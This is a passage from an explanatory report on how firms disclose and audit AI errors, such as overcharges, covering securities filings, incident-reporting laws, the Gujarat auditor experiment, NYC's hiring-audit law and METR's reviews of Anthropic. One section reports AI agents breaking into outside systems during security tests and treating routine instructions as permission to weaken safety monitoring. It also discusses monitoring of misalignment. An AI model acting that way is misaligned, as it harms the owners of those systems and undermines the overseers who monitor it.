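The SEC could act against AXA Rosenberg partly because the clients who lost money were investors. Securities law protects investors but not overcharged shoppers. Public companies in the United States have to disclose material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the company's shares. If a company with revenue of $50 billion overcharges its customers by $5 million, the error amounts to 0.01% of its revenue, which may be too little to matter to shareholders even if it matters to the customers.

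Allmendinger and colleagues collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies to test how well this system captures harm from AI. Their comparison covered 1,901 incidents with filings from both before and after the harm. Language models sorted the incidents and the passages about AI risk into 24 types of risk, and a human coder agreed closely with the labels in samples of 100. For each incident, the researchers checked whether the company had warned investors about that type of risk beforehand and whether it did so in its next filing.

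Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents themselves, or 1.7%. In another 23 cases they changed a risk warning to mention the technology, product or harm involved. For half of the incidents, the company's filings never mentioned even the general type of risk.

Companies have become much more willing to give general warnings. The share of incidents for which they didn't mention the relevant type of risk fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But a warning that AI might make mistakes doesn't reveal that it already has. When a company had warned of the right type of risk in a filing before an incident, it left the wording unchanged afterwards 45% of the time and made changes that added nothing about that risk another 44% of the time. Allmendinger and colleagues note that presenting a risk as hypothetical after it has happened can mislead investors. Facebook paid $100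 million in 2019 to settle SEC charges over how it had described the risk that others might misuse its users' data.

As described earlier, filings mentioned the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society. This gap also appears within Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, so it isn't just due to some companies disclosing more than others. Companies generally warn about crimes and failures involving their systems, but fraud is an exception. Filings did not cover 42% of incidents of fraud, scams and manipulation. In most incidents of this kind, someone else had misused the company's system. The victims bear most of the losses, and American law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post.

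Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single incident may be too small to be material at companies as large as Amazon and Apple. Amazon had warned of the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of 72.

The study also found that companies had warned of the relevant risk before 58% of incidents when they had only provided the AI system, but before 24% when they had only deployed it. A business using AI it didn't build, such as a retailer that buys pricing software, would be in the second group. Some of the gap may come from which companies were involved, since eight large firms account for most of the disclosures. Tesla, which makes its own driver-assistance software, had warned of the relevant risk before 93% of its incidents.

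The study coded incidents by type of harm, not by the system's commercial purpose, so its results don't compare growth uses with cost-cutting uses. The 1.7% is also not the share of all failures that firms report. A company might have told customers or a regulator about an incident without putting it in a securities filing. Every incident in the sample had already become public, so the study can't show how often companies report errors that only they know about.

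Of the 9,001 incidents the researchers collected, 6,771 involved no company that files with the SEC, so they fell outside its reporting system. OpenAI, which didn't file with the SEC during the study, was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

### What the news leaves out

Incident databases can fill some of these gaps, since they aren't limited to harms that matter to shareholders. But they rely mainly on news reports, and an overcharge only makes the news if somebody notices it, finds out that AI set the price, and persuades a journalist to cover it. When a chatbot tells a student to die, the harm is easy to notice, attribute to AI, and get covered, but hotel guests may not notice if a model adds 2% to a million bills.

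The incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected are weighted towards shocking events and famous companies. Malicious use, such as deepfake fraud, makes up 43% of them, while failures or limitations of the AI system itself make up only 13%. English-speaking companies are also over-represented.

Firms' own records would be a much better source. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, had hoped that companies would contribute them. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) concludes that they haven't done so on the scale intended, and attributes this to legal risk. People suing for damages usually have to show that harm occurred, and a company that keeps careful records of the harm its AI has done may have to hand them over. McGregor cites a trial over social media addiction in which a jury found Meta and Google liable in March 2026, with about 2,000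 similar lawsuits awaiting the outcome.

This is close to Arlen and Kraakman's argument, but it concerns writing things down rather than looking for them. The nH Predict case is evidence that the fear is reasonable. The judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about its internal AI Review Board, the kind of body a careful company would set up.

McGregor doesn't think companies ignore their failures. Many collect complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes as incident reports without describing anything as harm. McGregor recommends that companies' lawyers turn what they learn from incidents into instructions for engineers, in a form that doesn't increase the company's liability.

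That could well make products safer, but it has a drawback for people who have already lost money. An instruction to "add a check on weekend rates" helps the next guest but doesn't help a past guest discover that the hotel charged too much, or prove it in court. In the reporting model, the advice makes quiet fixes better and more common but does little to increase disclosure.

American states faced a similar choice over pollution. By the end of 1996, at least 18 of them protected companies' internal environmental audits from use as evidence, hoping companies would look harder for violations. Arlen and Kraakman concluded that these protections did not give companies adequate incentives to monitor, investigate and report. Protection makes it less risky for a company to look for violations, but doesn't by itself give it a reason to report what it finds.

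### Would a law require a firm to report an overcharge?

New laws on AI incidents mostly cover failures other than overcharging. Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, though not to the public. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An ordinary overcharge doesn't obviously fit any of these, though a lawyer might argue that a large enough loss of money is harm to property, or that a system that charged one ethnic group more had breached fundamental rights.

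Most pricing software would be exempt from the duty anyway because it isn't high-risk under the Act. The high-risk list includes pricing life and health insurance for individuals, and deciding who receives public benefits or has to repay them, but not pricing groceries or hotel rooms. An AI version of Robodebt, which was a cost-cutting use, could therefore fall under Article 73, while a supermarket's pricing model would not. If so, future official data might contain more failures of cost-cutting systems simply because the law covers more of those systems.

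The duty will also take longer than planned to have much effect. An amendment called the AI Omnibus came into force on July 27, 2026. It postponed the obligations for many stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until August 2, 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Because Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, it will probably produce few reports before those dates. The amendment also expands the role of the EU's AI Office to include receiving some of the serious incident reports, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

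California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. It would not require a shop to report that it had overcharged its customers. McGregor describes both this law and the EU's as limited to the most serious or safety-critical cases.

H.R. 9333, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, comes closest to covering pricing errors. Representative Deborah Ross and two colleagues introduced the bill in Congress on June 18, 2026. The House Science Committee sent it to the full House, according to the committee's record, *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*, but it has not become law. The committee's adopted text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), would set up a national database of AI "flaws", defined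 as conditions or behaviour that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not anyone is harmed. A fault that made a model charge more than the firm intended could plausibly qualify.

But reporting under the bill would be voluntary, and the bill offers no protection from lawsuits. A company deciding whether to report an overcharge would face much the same risks as it does now. It might be willing to report flaws that had harmed nobody, or that outsiders already knew about. A second bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would require reports to the Secretary of Commerce, but only from certain developers of AI models. Neither bill would require a retailer that only uses a pricing model to report the model's errors.

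Older laws for particular industries go further in some respects. Australia's breach-reporting rules for financial firms apply even when customers bear the whole loss. American companies that fail to report a release of hazardous substances can face fines or prison sentences for their staff, as Kaplow and Shavell note. In both cases the event triggers the duty, whatever technology was involved. A law built the same way could require a firm to report any overcharge above a certain total, and it wouldn't need to define AI.

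Even when reporting is mandatory, a firm can report only the errors it knows about. A duty to report errors can discourage firms from looking for them, for the reasons Arlen and Kraakman gave, unless the law also requires firms to check their systems or outside auditors do the checking.

### The incidents that AI companies do publish

OpenAI and Anthropic published an unusual number of their own failures in 2026, most of them involving agents that broke into systems or got around safeguards. According to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October. Later that month, it described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been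 told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

These companies published embarrassing failures, which suggests that firms don't always prefer silence. But disclosure probably cost them less than it would cost a retailer with a pricing fault. They don't have to refund millions of customers after a break-in, and being open about safety gains them some credibility with regulators and researchers. The owners of the affected systems might also have found traces of the intrusion and announced it first. In the reporting model, these circumstances correspond to a low *r* and a high *q′*, which make disclosure the best choice.

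Information Age reported that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare portal in June, and that the government didn't learn of it until September.

In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) questions whether the EU's AI Act required OpenAI to file a serious incident report that it submitted. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Herbosch (2026) argues that the Act did cover an incident involving OpenAI and the AI model host Hugging Face, but may not cover future ones. If the duty to report is this uncertain when an AI agent affects another company, a firm with a doubtful hotel bill is unlikely to volunteer a report.

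Few of the published incidents involve customers losing money. The closest is the Claude Code bug that probably used up subscribers' allowances too quickly. Anthropic explained it only after weeks of public complaints. Like the developers whom Google overcharged, these customers had usage records and a forum where they could compare them, so Anthropic and Google had little to gain by staying quiet.

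## Auditors, and who chooses and pays them

A firm that would rather not look for errors that cost its customers money may have to let an outside auditor look for them. Whether the auditor reports those errors depends partly on who hired the auditor.

### Why an auditor might look away

Most audited firms choose and pay their own auditor, and decide whether to rehire it the next year. What they want from an audit depends on who bears the loss. Undercharges cost a retailer money, so it has reason to pay for a thorough search for them. Customers bear the loss from overcharges, and the retailer may want those audited only to satisfy someone else, such as a regulator. In that case, the auditor that suits it best is a cheap one who finds nothing. The auditor may be able to do this without lying, by testing a few easy bills and accepting the manager's explanation of the odd ones.

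Suppose an auditor makes $20,000 a year from a client and expects to keep it for five more years. A damaging report would lose the client and cost the auditor $100,000. A false clean report carries some chance that a regulator checks the work and withdraws a licence worth $300,000. Considering only money, the auditor does better by reporting honestly only if that chance is above one in three. A regulator can change this calculation in two ways, both used in an experiment in India. It can check more often, or it can take away the client's power to choose its auditor, so that a damaging report no longer loses the auditor a client.

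### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Pollution is an outside loss, since the neighbours suffer it and the factory pays nothing unless the regulator acts. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure the pollution from its pipes and chimneys. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

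The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 plants for new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
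- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, whose auditors had no warning that this might happen. These auditors had reported that 93% of the plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but in the repeat readings only 41% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' figures lay between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported, which suggests that auditors wrote down a safe number without measuring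 anything.

Under the old rules, about 29% of readings across all pollutants falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new rules cut this by about 80%. The improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones, because firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at the plants assigned to them under the new rules.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. Part of this gap comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the highest readings shrinks the gap to between 0.11 and 0.14. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that honest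 audits changed what plants did where the regulator was likely to act on the results. When readings were above ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities more than 70% of the time, but it rarely did so for small violations.

Every plant under the new rules got the whole package, so the experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment of auditors, payment from a central fund, the higher fee and the repeat readings. The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it started a year later. Reported pollution at these plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, but nobody randomised the timing, so something else that changed that year might have caused the rise.

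Duflo and colleagues think the new rules depend on one another. Without checks, auditors can keep the higher fee and still skip the measurements. Even with occasional checks, they still benefit from a reputation for leniency if the plant can replace them. The paper estimates that the rules cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, but calls these figures far from definitive. The experiment lasted only two years, and the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors if it had run longer.

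### Drivers who choose their inspector

Competition usually protects customers, because a shop that overcharges loses them to a rival. But when the customer is the one being inspected, competition can harm other people. For example, a driver wants their car to pass an emissions test, but other people breathe its exhaust.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. The study didn't assign competitors at random, so places with many testing stations may differ in other ways, such as the age of the cars. But the lost customers are what we would expect if drivers were punishing strict inspectors, and a strict inspector loses more business when there is another one nearby.

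Inspectors also seem to have adjusted test results to fit the emissions limit. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that when a state tightened its limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. Drivers are unlikely to have repaired that many cars so quickly.

If a law made every retailer hire an auditor for its pricing software, a crowded market of auditors could produce worse audits than a small one, because a few large auditors would each have more reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept that argument but point out that recent American history gives little reason to rely on it. They cite credit-rating agencies as one market where the audited party pays.

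### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

Local Law 144, which New York City began enforcing in July 2023, is an early attempt to require audits of commercial AI. It covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Such software mostly cuts costs by saving recruiters' time, but its errors resemble those of lead scoring because a wrongly rejected applicant rarely learns why, and the employer never finds out how good that person would have been. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, employers must get an independent bias audit every year, post the results publicly and tell candidates that they use the software. Employers who break the law face civil penalties.

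Few employers posted the required documents. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for them. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. It applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider can't tell whether an employer with no audit on its website uses no such software, uses some but believes that its recruiters make the real decisions, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The share of covered employers that posted an audit could be anywhere from 4.6%, if every employer in the study used covered software, to 100%, if only the 18 that posted one did.

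The same discretion lets an employer that dislikes its audit result decide that its recruiters, rather than the software, made the decisions and that the law therefore doesn't apply. The posted audits will then make hiring software look fairer than it is. A simple remedy would be to require every employer above a certain size to file a statement, even if only to say that it uses no such software or why the law doesn't apply. Failing to file would then be a violation, as would filing a false statement. New York State's label for personalised prices has the same weakness as the hiring law, because a shopper who sees no label can't tell whether the price is ordinary or the shop wrongly decided that it didn't need a label.

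The city's enforcement did little to resolve the ambiguity. The State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review in December 2025 covering enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide from a compliance vendor, reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city's consumer and worker protection department had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) adds that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the department's compliance reviews and its handling of complaints. The department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

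The Comptroller repeated the city's checks, roughly as the engineering colleges had repeated the work of Gujarat's auditors. Otherwise, the official record would have shown one possible violation among 32 companies. But the city and the Comptroller were checking paperwork, so neither count shows whether any employer's software was biased.

### What METR saw that the public did not

Some AI companies now let outsiders read material that they won't publish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August 2026. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low. This is a rare case in which we can compare an outsider's judgement with what the public could see, although it doesn't involve AI used to raise revenue or cut costs.

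*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because its models had limited capabilities rather than because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

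The internal version of the report included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still judged the risk to be low, but one of their reasons looked weaker. A careful reader of the public report would have overestimated the monitoring and had no way to correct the mistake.

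The reviewers still had narrow access, because they read what Anthropic had written about itself, as an auditor might read a retailer's summary of its pricing errors without seeing any bills. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions after its feedback. That reflects well on both sides, but outsiders would not be able to count any harsher reviews that a company vetoed.

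METR had much closer access for two reviews it published in November. Its staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). One question was how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the public risk report said the speedup was "not yet" a factor of two, while the private version gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk had been low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

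Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR could still tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material.

METR took no money from Anthropic for the November assessment, only free use of its models, so it had no fee to lose, and the case is better evidence about access than about payment. Anthropic still chose METR and decided what it could see. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answers "No", citing METR's social ties to Anthropic's employees, its small staff, and Anthropic's ability to withdraw whatever authority it grants. In the terms of the Gujarat experiment, METR's arrangement removes the client's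 payment but not the client's choice of evaluator, and no second evaluator repeats any of the work.

In mid-October Anthropic announced that it would give up some control, although it could still redact any non-public information from METR's November reviews. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, quotes the new terms for a team of six METR researchers. Anthropic can't veto what they publish and can demand redactions only in categories fixed in advance, such as customers' data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. A retailer could offer its auditor the same terms, but nothing yet requires it to.

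### What an audit of a growth system would need

Nobody appears to have tried Gujarat's auditing rules on pricing or lead-scoring software. Smoke emissions have an official limit, and a second team can repeat a reading ten days later. A price offered to one customer may change within an hour, so the firm has to keep records from the start if anyone is to check it later.

The log for a pricing system should record every price, along with the time, the software version, the customer data used to set the price, and the amount the customer finally paid. For lead scoring, the log should record every score and which leads the salespeople called.

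The auditor also needs something to compare the prices with. Rerunning the firm's software isn't enough, because it will repeat any mistakes. AXA Rosenberg's model, for example, would have mixed up decimals and percentages on every run. A separate program, written from the firm's stated rules and promises, could recalculate a random sample of prices. If a trained model sets the price and no rule exists, the auditor can still check whether the inputs were accurate, whether promised discounts and maximum prices were applied, and whether changing a fact that should be irrelevant changes the price.

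An auditor can find a common fault with a modest random sample. If 1% of bills are wrong, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong bill. If one bill in a thousand is wrong, the auditor needs about 3,000 for the same chance. The auditor should draw the sample, since a firm that picks the bills could pick only correct ones.

Auditors need to count both overcharges and undercharges, and to record the date on which staff found each error they have already fixed. If the firm corrects undercharges within a week and overcharges within a year, those dates will show it directly. A count of uncorrected errors is weaker evidence, as the shop inspections showed, and it needs a large sample. An auditor has to find about 200 errors to have an 80% chance of telling a 60–40 split between overcharges and undercharges from an even one. If 2% of bills are wrong, that means rechecking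 10,000 of them, which is reasonable for software but not by hand. For lead scoring, the equivalent is to call some low-ranked leads at random, so that the audit counts missed buyers as well as wasted calls.

An auditor could detect effects that can't be seen in any single bill by using a holdout, a group of customers whose prices come from a simple list that runs on separate code. The auditor could then compare the share of these customers who come back, complain or ask for refunds with the share among everyone else.

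When looking for errors at customers' expense, the auditor should above all examine customers who never complained. Suppose a firm has 10,000 customers, of whom 100 complain about their bills, and 30 of those turn out to be right. The firm might report that it overcharged 30 people. The auditor then checks 500 of the 9,900 who didn't complain and finds that ten of them paid too much. At that rate, about 198 of the 9,900 were overcharged, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 95 to 360. Complaints would have revealed about one overcharge in eight. The volunteers who compared Instacart's prices did a version of this from outside the company, without the logs.

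None of these tests removes the auditor's reason to go easy on a client. A regulator could collect a fee from every large firm that uses individual pricing, assign the auditors, and pay a second team to repeat part of each audit. Learning how a large retailer's software works takes time, so changing auditors every year would be wasteful. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases.

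### Cost, trade secrets and privacy

Firms would object to the cost, and small firms would be right to. Gujarat's figures can't be applied to software, and nobody knows what this kind of audit would cost. But a firm that already logs its prices has done the expensive part, and the law could exempt firms below a certain revenue. The holdout also reduces revenue, because customers in it don't get the more profitable prices. If the pricing system raises revenue by 5% and the holdout contains 2% of customers, the firm gives up about 0.1% of revenue. Growth teams give up similar amounts to run their own experiments.

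A retailer may also regard its pricing model as its most valuable secret. METR's reviews show that an outsider can study confidential material without publishing it, but the public then gets a conclusion without most of the evidence. This should be less of a problem for pricing audits, because an auditor can publish the share of customers who paid too much, the total overcharge and how long it lasted without revealing how the model works. The harder problem is an auditor who serves several competing retailers and learns all their prices. RealPage's critics object to this kind of pooling, so the rules would have to forbid auditors from carrying data from one client to another.

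Privacy is the objection with the least satisfactory answer. To recalculate an individual price, the auditor needs the personal data behind it, which customers never agreed to share for an audit. The auditor can work on the firm's own computers with names removed and copy only totals. That protects customers reasonably well when the auditor is checking whether the software used its data correctly. It doesn't help when the data itself is wrong, as in Home Depot's records, because the auditor may have to ask customers to discover the error. Some of the sampled customers would then be contacted by a stranger who knows what they bought, and the auditor would need their permission before going further. Those who agree may differ from those who refuse, which makes the estimate less certain.
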